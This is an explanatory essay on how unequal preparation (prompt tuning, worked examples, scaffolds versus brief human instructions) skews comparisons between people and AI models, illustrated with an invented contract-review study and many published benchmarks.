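# Unequal elicitation effort in comparisons of people and AI models

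## What each side is given before the test begins

Unequal elicitation effort is a flaw in comparisons between people and AI models in which researchers work much harder to get one side to show what it can do. Often the model gets a prompt that an engineer has reworded many times, plus solved examples and supporting software, while the people get a page of instructions that someone wrote once. The two scores then reflect the difference in preparation as well as any difference in ability, and a reader can't separate the two from the scores alone.

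In these studies, the people's score is the human baseline against which the model's score is compared. A model that matches the baseline is called "human-level", and one that beats it is called "superhuman". Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the public rankings for language understanding. They found the human baseline in 8th place on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English-language tasks, and in 30th place on SQuAD2.0, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles. After looking at how researchers had obtained those baselines, they concluded that the evidence did not establish superhuman ability, though it also did not show that people were still better.

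More recent claims extend to professional work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tests AI models and physicians on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenAI's o3 model, running inside software that simulates a panel of physicians, reached 80% accuracy, while generalist physicians averaged 20%. Some unfairness in preparation probably wouldn't explain the whole gap, but its exact size depends on how each side was prepared.

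### Terms, with an invented example

Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model could take over part of its contract review. It collects 200 contract clauses, some of which shift liability, meaning that they move a loss onto a party who would not otherwise bear it. A model marks whether each clause shifts liability, and a group of paid lawyers does the same. Both sides see the same text, use the same reference material and have the same time, so only their preparation can differ.

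Elicitation is everything that researchers do, short of retraining, to get a person or a model to show what they can do on a task. For a lawyer, retraining would be something like taking a course in liability law. The term comes from the testing of models. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as work that unlocks a model's latent abilities after training, and calls it "part science, part craft". It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines the term in nearly the same way.

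Both definitions cover only models, for no good reason. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, extends the idea to people, stating that too little elicitation leads researchers to underestimate a human baseline just as it leads them to underestimate a model. In these tests, an artificially low human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

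Elicitation effort is the amount of work done to prepare one side for the test. Researchers can measure it in hours, revisions, money, or the number of test items they looked at during that work.

Most of the effort goes into a few kinds of material:

- The task explanation is the text that sets out what to do and what counts as a correct answer. For a model it is a prompt, and for the lawyers it is their instructions. In the contract example it would have to settle whether a cap on the supplier's damages counts as shifting liability, since a cap leaves the customer with part of the loss.
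- A worked example is a sample item shown with its answer before the test. Researchers call it a "few-shot" example when they give it to a model. A model that gets a task explanation at most, and no worked examples, takes the test zero-shot.
- A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that splits up its work, manages its context (the text it has in view), or has it retry or vote.

### The model's preparation

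An engineer on the contract project starts with a short prompt, perhaps one line asking whether the clause shifts liability. She runs it on a few dozen clauses and reads the answers the model got wrong. Some errors are trivial, such as writing a paragraph where the scoring script required one word. Others are misreadings, such as treating every cap on damages as a shift in liability. She rewords the prompt to fix the answer format and adds a sentence about caps.

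The next run goes better, so she adds three or four worked examples of the kinds of clause the model still gets wrong. She then asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. After that she builds a small scaffold that gives the model each clause five times and takes the majority answer. She now has scores for half a dozen versions, and the paper reports the best one.

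A careful engineer does all this on development items, which she uses to improve the prompt and keeps out of the final test. If she tunes on the 200 test clauses, part of the improvement comes from fitting the prompt to those particular clauses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks tuning on test items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

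*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) documents a case of the same routine. It compared models from OpenAI and other developers with professionals on work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation ranked the deliverables without knowing who or what had produced each one. After the main comparison, the OpenAI team examined GPT-5's failures and found that many were formatting errors. The team wrote a prompt that told the model to check its work rigorously, render files as images to inspect the layout, avoid unusual characters and be less wordy. They also improved the scaffold, partly by having the model produce four versions of each deliverable and having another copy of GPT-5 choose among them.

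The new prompt removed a black-square defect that had affected over half of GPT-5's PDFs. It also cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. The model looked at its own output in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the experts' preference for its work rose by 5 percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the prompt as general to this kind of work and the gains as easy. They kept the experiment separate from their headline results, so readers can see the effect of the extra effort, whereas many papers include only the final version.

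Five points is a real difference when a model is close to parity, and the best model in the headline comparison won or tied 47.6% of the time. But revision does not always help. Before its main study, *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested five prompting strategies on 20 questions with five models, in English and Chinese, three times each, for a total of 3,000 responses. Results varied no more between strategies than between runs, and the main study used zero-shot prompts. The models still got a prompt search, and few groups of human participants get anything similar.

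Some teams stop refining their prompts well short of the best version. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), the researchers revised their prompts on a small set of project documents excluded from the final evaluation, and froze the wording once both models gave consistent outputs. They deliberately left out worked examples because they wanted to test the models' reasoning rather than find the best prompt. This is modest effort by current standards, but it still included a round of examining errors and removing ambiguities.

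### The people's preparation

The lawyers' side of the contract project takes an afternoon to prepare. Someone on the team writes half a page of instructions and perhaps shows it to a colleague. The team may run a pilot with two or three lawyers, mainly to check that the web form works, before sending the clauses to everyone. If half the lawyers count caps on damages as shifting liability and half do not, the team learns this only when it analyses the answers, after it has paid for them. The engineer ran into the same ambiguity in her first hour and fixed it by adding a sentence.

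Published studies vary in how much they prepare human participants, though a single set of instructions is typical. For *AwarenessBench* (2026), 36 people (high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers, twelve of each) received a written instruction sheet. Most of it covered the test conditions, including the expected length of the session (at most about five hours), a recommended break every 60 to 90 minutes, and the aids they could use. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), each participant did two practice items and then answered one question about one sentence. The researchers had a sound reason to use a single trial, since it prevents fatigue and keeps people from learning the pattern, but it also gives participants no chance to get better at the task.

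A third approach gives people the same text as the model. In *GAIN* (2026), seven crowdworkers judged each of 1,200 workplace scenarios, following instructions identical to the models' prompt except for the response format. *GAIN* also added attention checks to filter out careless answers. However, a text that suits a model may not suit a crowdworker.

Some older human baselines involved more preparation than their reputation suggests. According to Declerck and colleagues, the SuperGLUE team gave crowdworkers a short training phase with 30 sample items for each of six tasks, and admitted only those who scored at or above the median. Other tasks in the same collection took their baselines from earlier papers. For one of these, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the annotators were not lexicographers and had no list of the word's senses. So one benchmark can contain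 both well-prepared and poorly prepared baselines, and you can't see this from a single overall human score. Declerck and colleagues also found that papers often don't report the guidelines and training, so readers can't tell whether anyone revised the instructions. They recommend training and paying people properly, to match the effort that goes into improving systems.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can build working AI agents, and two people attempted each task for comparison. Like the model, they could question a simulated business user about what was wanted. They also had an AI coding assistant and a soft limit of four hours. The model scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks. The result is noisy with only two people per task, but it is hard to attribute to neglect of the human participants.

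### Why the effort differs

Cost explains most of the difference in preparation. A prompt revision takes minutes, and the engineer can run the new version on the same clauses, because a model keeps no memory of the last run unless someone supplies one. A lawyer who has already seen the clauses can't be tested on them as a newcomer. For this reason, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, admitted only participants who had never taken part in one of their laboratory's tasks. Researchers therefore have to recruit and pay new people for each new version of the instructions.

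At \$70 each, the 36 participants in *AwarenessBench* cost \$2,520 for one round. The sentence-processing study collected 5,380 answers at £0.30 each, or about £1,600 in total, for a task that takes under two minutes. Professional work is far more expensive. A task in GDPval takes an expert seven hours on average, so if the 220 tasks in its public subset are typical, having professionals redo them after reviewing their mistakes would take around 1,500 hours of skilled labour. The model needed a better prompt, but revising it also took expert time, because grading took over an hour per comparison. Revising a prompt is cheap only where a script can mark the answers.

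Where scripts can prepare an AI model for a test, the human share of that work is now shrinking towards zero. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote and refined the scaffolds for other models, and accuracy on the validation items rose over successive rounds. The number of rounds correlated only weakly with the final score (0.17), so counting revisions is a poor way to measure what the effort achieved. Instructions for human participants can't be refined without people, because somebody still has to read them and take the test.

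Research on people usually needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks consent, pay and risk, and a substantial change to the protocol may need approval too. Testing a model on contract clauses doesn't need this approval, so it avoids the delay of ethics review.

The researchers' own training matters too. Cowley and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to expect every machine-learning researcher to learn enough psychology to design these studies alone. As an example, they cite a claim to have beaten people at image classification that was based on one human annotator. Publication habits also suggest gaps in training, although the most quoted figure is weak evidence. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) cites a finding that 0.8% of language-processing papers mention ethics review, but notes that many papers in the field involve no participants.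 A second survey cited there is stronger evidence because it looked at papers that did use crowdworkers and found that only 17% mentioned payment. Practice has been improving. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) found that mentions of review were already increasing, and several of the newer studies above report both pay and approval.

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) describes how participants in psychology laboratories typically read the instructions and then go through short demonstrations with an experimenter, who confirms that they have understood. If researchers with a background in psychology prepare people this way but give a model only a bare question, the imbalance reverses in favor of the human participants.

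Unequal preparation can favour either side. A model given a much-revised prompt and a scaffold will look stronger than it is relative to people given one page of instructions. A model tested zero-shot will look weaker than it is when compared with people who had instructions, training and feedback. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the second kind of comparison in a dispute over deeply nested sentences.

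## Decide what "equal" should mean for the comparison

The company in the contract example has to decide what it wants to find out before it can prepare both sides equally. Its managers may want to know whether a language model can recognise a shift in liability as well as a lawyer can. To test that ability, the company needs both sides at their best, so the model should have a well-developed prompt, and the lawyers should know what counts as a shift and have practised on some clauses. Or the managers may want to know whether to hand the model part of next year's contract review. Then the company should compare the model as it would set it up for that work with the lawyers it employs, briefed as they normally are. The model could do better than the lawyers in one comparison and worse in the other.

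A third purpose is to find out whether a model responds the way people do. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call this "human-like" performance and distinguish it from "human-level" performance, which only means equal accuracy. They gave 117 online participants questions from nine benchmarks on matters such as morality, irony and social situations. The participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time when they had to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones. Ying and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt some of the answer keys, though someone testing ability might suspect instead that the participants didn't know what the benchmark meant by "supportive". Coaching participants until they agreed with the key would spoil data on how people ordinarily judge such remarks,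 but it might be exactly what a test of their ability needed.

### Four meanings of equal

The simplest rule is to give people and models instructions with the same wording. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) roughly followed this rule to study whether labeling a story's author as human or AI changes how people and models judge it. The models' prompts mirrored the human participants' instructions. The rule suits a study of how one label affects two kinds of reader, but it works less well for the contract clauses. If the instruction is "mark every clause that shifts liability", a lawyer who has worked with the instruction's author for years already knows whether the company counts a cap on damages. The model and a freelance lawyer who joined the study yesterday have only the instruction.

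The same words can also favour the model. If its training data contained thousands of contract-review questions in the same format, it needs hardly any explanation, while the lawyers still have to work out how to fill in the form. A high score then doesn't show that the model followed the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) checks for this in small language models by giving a model the same input under two instructions, one normal and one that sets a different, clearly defined objective, and scoring both responses against the original answer key. A model that still gives the original answer under the changed instruction has ignored that instruction and done the familiar task instead. The contract team could run a similar check by asking only for clauses that shift liability onto the customer and seeing whether the model still marks all the others.

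A better rule is to give both sides the same information, in whatever form suits each. The lawyers might get the rule about caps in a short briefing, and the model as a line in its prompt. This removes the advantage of the lawyer who knows the author. But a change of form can make the same facts much harder to use. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text, with numbers standing for colours, and 5.6% when it received them as images. People, who saw images, solved 73%.

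o3 looked slightly better than people or far worse, depending on the format. It isn't obvious which format gives models the same information as people. The images matched what people saw, but the models struggled even to recover the size of the grid from them. The text represented colours as numbers, which gave the models an order that people never had. In one puzzle, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may read the images better, but a team would still have to decide which format is fair.

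Equal effort is the easiest rule to audit, since a reader can check the hours or the money. Suppose the company allows forty hours for each side. The engineer can try dozens of prompts on her development clauses in that time, while her colleague can write the lawyers' instructions, wait for a few pilot lawyers to try them, and perhaps revise them twice. Equal hours therefore produce very different amounts of improvement. The two sides may also start at different distances from their best. If the model already does as well as it can after five hours, the other thirty-five won't improve it, while the lawyers may still be confused about caps when their forty run out.

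The most demanding rule is to develop each side until more work stops helping. The engineer revises the prompt until the score on the development clauses levels off, and her colleague revises the instructions, with new lawyers each time, until the lawyers' score levels off too. In principle this is the right target for a claim about ability, because such a claim is about what each side can do.

In practice it is hard to know when more elicitation would no longer improve either side's score. A flat score may only mean that the engineer has run out of ideas. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem when it has to answer directly and solve it when it can write out its reasoning first. An engineer who only reworded the question would have seen the score level off and stopped too early. A lawyer, by contrast, keeps improving for years. At some point extra instruction,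 such as a course in liability law, becomes retraining rather than elicitation, and the researchers have to choose where that point lies and report it. Pushing both sides until they stop improving is also the wrong target for the question about next year's contract review, because no company trains its staff that far.

For a claim about ability, a reasonable policy is to try to improve the performance of both people and models until further effort stops helping, and at a minimum to give both the same information. The policy should also include reporting the effort made on each side, so that readers can judge how close each came to its best.

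### Performance and competence

The reason for wanting each side at its best comes from cognitive science, which distinguishes performance, what a person or system does on a given test, from competence, what they can do under fair conditions. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected it. When a native English speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", she has made a slip, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know the past tense of "swim". But if she fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin, she probably doesn't know Mandarin. A researcher can't tell from the test score alone which kind of failure has occurred.

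Firestone's examples come from psychologists who study minds that can't follow instructions. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which could reflect either poor motor control or not knowing that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists then showed infants small puppet shows, which need no motor skill. The infants looked longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised, so their apparent failure with the toys had come from the motor demands of the test.

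A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, this result made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

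From similar work on image recognition, Firestone draws three rules for a fair comparison:

- Put human limits on the machine. Researchers can alter an image of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, and a vision system will label it a dog. Elsayed and colleagues repeated this with systems that first passed the image through a model of the human retina. The alterations that still worked were large enough to add doglike features, and people who saw the images briefly called them dogs too. Part of the original difference lay in the eye.
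- Put the machine's limits on people. Vision systems label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which looks absurd until one remembers that they must pick from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, people agreed with the machines more often than chance.
- Fit the task to each side, even if the tasks then differ. Ullman and colleagues found that people suddenly stop recognising an object when the visible patch of it shrinks past a critical size, while machine accuracy declines gradually. But experiments on people had selected those patches. Funke and colleagues used patches that suited the machine, and its accuracy dropped sharply as well.

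For the contract clauses, the first rule might mean that the model gets one attempt at each clause, as a lawyer does, without a scaffold that takes a majority vote. The second might mean that the lawyers have to answer yes or no and can't write "it depends". The third justifies wording the model's prompt differently from the lawyers' instructions. Firestone doesn't expect every study to follow all three rules. He wants researchers who report a difference either to run a further experiment that allows for such limits or to argue that the limits don't matter.

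He also gives a case in which fair conditions did not remove the difference between people and machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and human limits couldn't explain a result in which people did better. The finding applies to that type of network, which is now old.

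These networks took no instructions, so the cases cover only part of the problem. With language models, the wording of the task can also cause problems. Millière and Rathkopf, whose nested-sentence example appeared earlier, define competence as the capacity to meet the standard of success "under fair testing conditions". An earlier version of their paper used "ideal conditions". The newer wording is more useful because researchers can create and defend fair conditions, while ideal ones are unattainable.

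Their main concern is what they call auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires that aren't part of the ability in question. Hu and Frank, for example, tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and they also checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results, so the explicit question was adding difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar case, in which a model without the usual instruction training couldn't answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, though the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers suggested that it might have the ability.

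People often disagree about which demands are auxiliary. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models match or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool, while a person can look at the key. But keeping track of positions is arguably part of reasoning in an unfamiliar alphabet. The company will face the same question with caps on damages. If it wants to know whether the model understands liability, its policy on caps is auxiliary and belongs in the prompt. But if it wants to know whether the model would have spotted the problem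 unaided, explaining the policy gives away part of the answer.

"Auxiliary" could become an excuse for any failure. The safeguard is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again, as the psychologists did with the infants and with Nim.

Some linguists doubt that the distinction applies to language models at all. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) notes that people find nested sentences harder with each level of nesting, which suggests that limited working memory hides their real knowledge. It finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. Millière and Rathkopf have some evidence on the other side, though from a different task. They tested an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated steps before it answers. The test sentence described someone who needs larger jars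 because the glow sticks are too big. With a few steps the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and with more steps it favoured "glow sticks". Neither side has settled the question for language models in general. But a researcher planning a comparison only needs to know that a model's score depends on its preparation, so a low score after poor preparation doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

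High scores can mislead too. Beger and colleagues asked the models to write down the rule behind each ConceptARC answer. On the text version, the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, even where accuracy was about equal. In the contract example, a heavily tuned prompt might lead the model to mark clauses by a stock phrase that happens to go with shifted liability in this collection. Tuning the prompt until the score stopped improving would then push the score above the model's competence.

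### Which people, and at what level

"People at their best" is also less clear than it sounds. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". He borrows this criticism from animal research, where some studies tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then attributed the difference in results to species.

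Buckner's main example from AI is the complaint that neural networks need vastly more training examples than people do. He estimates that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets tens of thousands of examples, counting the many angles from which the infant sees the toy and the later replays of the experience in memory. The estimate is rough, and he admits that it is hard to say which features of human learning should count. People overrate human performance in a similar way when they say that no lawyer would miss a particular clause. They are picturing a rested expert, but a lawyer who reached that clause at number 160 of 200 may well have missed it.

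Measuring people avoids imagining a baseline that is too high, but a measured baseline can just as easily be too low. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which ConceptARC is modelled. The workers had more preparation than most, with animated instructions, a practice puzzle they had to solve before going on, and a quiz on the rules. They had three attempts at each puzzle and were told after each one whether it was right. On the harder half of the puzzles, they averaged 47.8% on the first attempt and 64.2% after three. On the easier half, they averaged 76.2% after three.

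Yet for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the puzzle solved it. LeGris and colleagues read the averages as performance, which would change with the pay, the time pressure or the pool of workers, and the 790 as a sign of human competence. Both figures are useful, but the 790 describes what a group can do collectively, since no individual tried more than a handful of puzzles and about one in six of those who worked on the harder half solved none. It should be compared with a model that also gets many attempts and receives credit if any of them succeeds.

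The choice between these baselines can change the conclusion. According to Beger and colleagues, a pre-release version of o3 in its high-effort setting scored 88% on a separate set of 100 ARC puzzles, far above the average person's score on the harder public half but well below the 98.8% of puzzles that at least one person solved. The puzzle sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but o3 would have counted as better than people by the first baseline and not by the second. For the contract review, the company should compare the model with its typical lawyer if it is thinking of replacing lawyers, and with its most accurate lawyers, given good instructions, if it wants to claim that the model has passed human ability.

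### When unequal effort is the realistic comparison

A good argument against equal effort is that writing one prompt takes much less time than coaching a whole team. The company writes the prompt once and then uses it on every clause. If the engineer spends 80 hours on it and the company reviews 20,000 clauses a year, that is about 14 seconds per clause in the first year. Giving 80 hours of coaching to each of twenty lawyers would take 1,600 hours, and the company would have to coach every new hire as well. A sensible manager would put many hours into the prompt and give the staff a short briefing, so a test that equalised the two would measure an arrangement that nobody is going to adopt.

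This argument is right about coaching, but it doesn't justify giving people badly written instructions. The company can reuse a good page of instructions almost as easily as a good prompt, since the only extra time needed is the time each person takes to read it. The argument also doesn't justify an unequal study unless the study is realistic about both the people and the prompt. The people have to be those who do the work now, with their years of experience and usual guidance, not freelancers with half a page of instructions. The prompt has to be one that the company could write and maintain, including the revisions it will need when the model or the contracts change.

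If those conditions hold, the company can conclude that, on clauses like its own, this model with this prompt was more accurate than its lawyers were with their usual briefing. That is a good reason to consider moving the work. It doesn't show that the model is better than lawyers at recognising liability, let alone "superhuman", or how the lawyers would do after ten minutes on the rule about caps. If caps caused most of their errors, better instructions might close the gap at little expense. A company seriously considering replacing people should therefore add a second group of lawyers with improved instructions, because keeping the staff and briefing them properly is one of its options.

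Scoring should stay the same even when preparation differs on purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes this distinction for comparisons between models in a guide published in July 2026. The guide says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but may vary prompts and settings depending on their goal. An evaluator testing whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another should use that prompt on both, while an evaluator measuring what each model is capable of should find the conditions under which it performs best. The guide also advises that tests should reflect real conditions of use as far as practical, which supports the company's lopsided comparison when the question is about next year's contract review.

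The guide doesn't cover instructions for human participants, but the same line works for them. The company should grade the model and the lawyers against the same answer key, with the same ruling on caps, and any human grader shouldn't know whose answer they are grading. The company also has to make sure that the scoring rule has the same effect on both sides. A script that accepts only "yes" or "no" could reject a correct answer because the model wrote it as a sentence, a problem that lawyers who click a button don't face.

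## Write the task explanation for people and for models

Grading people and models by the same answer key is only fair if both know which answers it counts as correct. In the contract example, the key counts some caps on damages as shifting liability but not others, and nobody can work out that policy from the clauses alone. The easiest way to give the lawyers and the model the same information is to put it in one neutral specification, then base both the lawyers' instructions and the model's prompt on it.

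### What a solver has to know

The specification for the contract clauses has to cover these points:

- The goal is the decision the solver has to make, which here is whether a clause shifts liability.
- The label definitions fix what each answer means. "Yes" means that the clause makes a party bear a loss it would not bear if the clause were missing.
- The edge cases are the items on which competent people would disagree without a ruling, such as caps on damages.
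- The answer format is yes or no, with no "it depends".
- The scoring rule sets out how answers turn into points.

The task explanation needs to include the scoring rule because it changes what a sensible solver does. A cautious lawyer marks a doubtful clause because, in practice, a missed liability costs a client more than an extra minute of reading. If the scoring rule penalises missed clauses and false alarms equally, that caution lowers her score even though her judgement of the clause is sound.

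The people who wrote the answer key already know most of the edge cases, so they should go through the key and write down every ruling they made. The engineer will find more when she tries her first prompts on the development clauses. Whenever she finds an ambiguity, she should add the ruling to the specification as well as the prompt, so that the lawyers get it too.

A terse version of the task explanation might be:

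> Does this clause shift liability? Answer yes or no.

A full version might be:

> You will see clauses from supply contracts. For each one, answer "yes" if it shifts liability, meaning that it makes a party bear a loss the party would not bear without the clause. Otherwise answer "no". A cap on damages counts as a shift if it applies to one party, but not if it applies equally to both. A promise to cover the other party's losses counts, but a duty to buy insurance does not count on its own. If any sentence in the clause shifts liability, answer "yes" for the whole clause. If the clause refers to a part of the contract that you cannot see, judge only the text you can see. Each clause is worth one point. A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" count the same, and a blank counts as wrong.

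Suppose that 30 of the 200 test clauses cap one party's damages. A lawyer who gets the terse version and assumes that caps never count will get all 30 wrong and lose 15 points. If half the lawyers make that assumption, the average human score falls by 7.5 points, even though their knowledge of liability hasn't changed. The terse version is still useful if the company wants to see how people and models do without its policy on caps, but then both should get it.

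### Derive two versions and compare them

The lawyers' version can be a page with a heading for each kind of clause and two buttons for the answer. The model's version can include the sentence "you will see one clause", because the model handles each clause separately, and can ask for a final line containing only "yes" or "no", because a script will read it. The layout, order, tone and way of answering can differ between the versions, but the definitions, rulings and scoring must be the same.

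To check this, someone who wrote neither version should number the facts in the specification and look for each one in both texts. The same person should then look through everything else the solver sees. For the lawyers, that includes the recruitment email, the consent form and anything the recruiter told them on the phone. For the model, it includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), the descriptions of any tools, and messages that the scaffold sends, such as a request to try again and look out for caps. Part of the check might look like this:

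| Fact | Lawyers' side | Model's side | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on one party's damages counts | Under the heading "Caps" | In the prompt | Nothing |
| A cap on both parties does not count | Under the heading "Caps" | Missing | Add it to the prompt |
| A blank counts as wrong | Missing, but the web form requires an answer | In the prompt | Nothing |
| Most clauses do not shift liability | The recruiter mentioned it | Missing | Tell both sides, or recruit new lawyers |

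This comparison won't catch a fact that neither side was given. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 521 people and three AI models puzzles with three to eight correct answers each. Both sides saw the same text above each puzzle, labelled "TASK", "RULES" and "OUTPUT", which is a good pattern for a specification. In one kind of puzzle, the solver had to make 24 from four numbers. The researchers accepted solutions that passed through fractions or negative numbers, but the rules didn't mention them. A solver who assumed that only whole numbers were allowed would never have given some of the accepted answers. This might have mattered, because the study was about which correct answers each side chooses, but nothing in the results shows that it did. To find gaps like this, the company has to compare the specification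 with the script that marks the answers.

### Identical or adapted text

Some researchers give people and models nearly the same task explanation. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, tested whether models grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father remarks how pleasant it is. The solver picks what he meant from four options. The human baseline came from 374 people in earlier experiments, and Hu and colleagues built the models' prompts from the instructions those people had read.

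They made only small changes, putting "Task:" in front of the instructions and adding labels such as "Scenario:", "Options:" and "Answer:" to mark the parts of each question. They also replaced the last sentence of the instructions, "Please answer as quickly as possible", with a list of the permitted answers, such as 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Removing the request for speed makes sense for a model, which can't decide to hurry. But the people had still been asked to work quickly, which probably lowered their accuracy somewhat. The models couldn't write out any reasoning before answering, because Hu and colleagues took whichever answer number the model rated most probable straight after the prompt. It is hard to say which restriction lowered accuracy more. If the aim is to compare ability, it is better to drop the request for speed from the human instructions as well.

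The instructions also asked both people and models for "the best answer" without defining "best", and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their answers are correct only by a norm that individual people may not share. The largest models came close to people on some of the seven tasks and did worst on humour, irony and remarks that break the rules of conversation, such as changing the subject to avoid a question. Because people and models were given identical wording, these weaknesses are less likely to come from a difference in explanation, but a fuller explanation might still have helped the models more than the people.

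Giving people and models identical text has the advantage that any reader can check it. A researcher who writes two versions can unintentionally help one side, for example by explaining a difficult rule more clearly in the version she has worked on longer. But even studies with shared text usually add something on one side. The models in the puzzle study also got a prompt telling them to solve the puzzle in the image and give the first correct answer that came to mind, which the text above the puzzles didn't mention. The people read the line "Return exactly one line", followed by a template with placeholders, which is natural for a model whose answers go to a script but odd for a person.

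Firestone gives an example of why identical conditions can be a mistake. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. Paying them all in dollars would make the conditions identical but the comparison useless. People and language models both read English, so their task explanations can differ less than these rewards do, but identical wording can still be a mistake for details such as how to submit an answer.

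I think the company should use adapted versions that contain the same facts. It should also run the model on the lawyers' text, which costs almost nothing. If the model scores about the same on both texts, the wording didn't matter much. Otherwise, the company should report both scores.

Researchers need to define "about the same" before they test for it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school entrance exam, uses a suitable method. It ran eight models with three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed its reasoning steps, and a prompt that demanded only the letter of the answer. It then applied an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 2 percentage points. An ordinary significance test can't show that results are about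 the same, since it may find no difference simply because there are too few questions.

The company's 200 clauses would be too few for such a narrow margin. If the model gets a tenth of the clauses right with only one of the two texts, the 90% interval for the difference extends nearly four points in either direction. The company could accept a wider margin or use more clauses. Finding no effect in one small test wouldn't show that the wording is harmless.

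### How wording moves people

People are surprisingly good at guessing the task when instructions are unhelpful. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using natural language inference, a task in which the solver decides whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier work had found that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading prompts as with good ones. Some researchers took this as a sign that models don't use instructions the way people do, but nobody had tested people with the same prompts.

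Webson and colleagues took 22 prompts from the earlier work and combined them with sentence pairs to make 194 test items. Five prompts described the task properly. Ten misleadingly asked for something else, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or whether two sentences meant the same thing. Five contained only an irrelevant remark, and two contained no instruction at all. The researchers collected 597 responses from online workers. Each worker saw one test item and answered yes or no, without feedback, so nobody could learn the task through practice.

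People mostly did the inference task even when the instructions were irrelevant. One prompt consisted of a complaint about inflections and thanks to God that Middle English got rid of most of them. People still scored 0.79, about the same as the four models, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. When people see two sentences and a choice between yes and no, they seem to assume by default that the question is whether one sentence follows from the other.

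The results were different with misleading instructions. The researchers chose items for which the inference task and the task in the instructions had opposite answers, so they could tell which task each person was doing. People followed the instructions. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people scored 0 on the inference task, while the models T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1. Overall, GPT-4 followed the misleading prompts more often than the older models did, but its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

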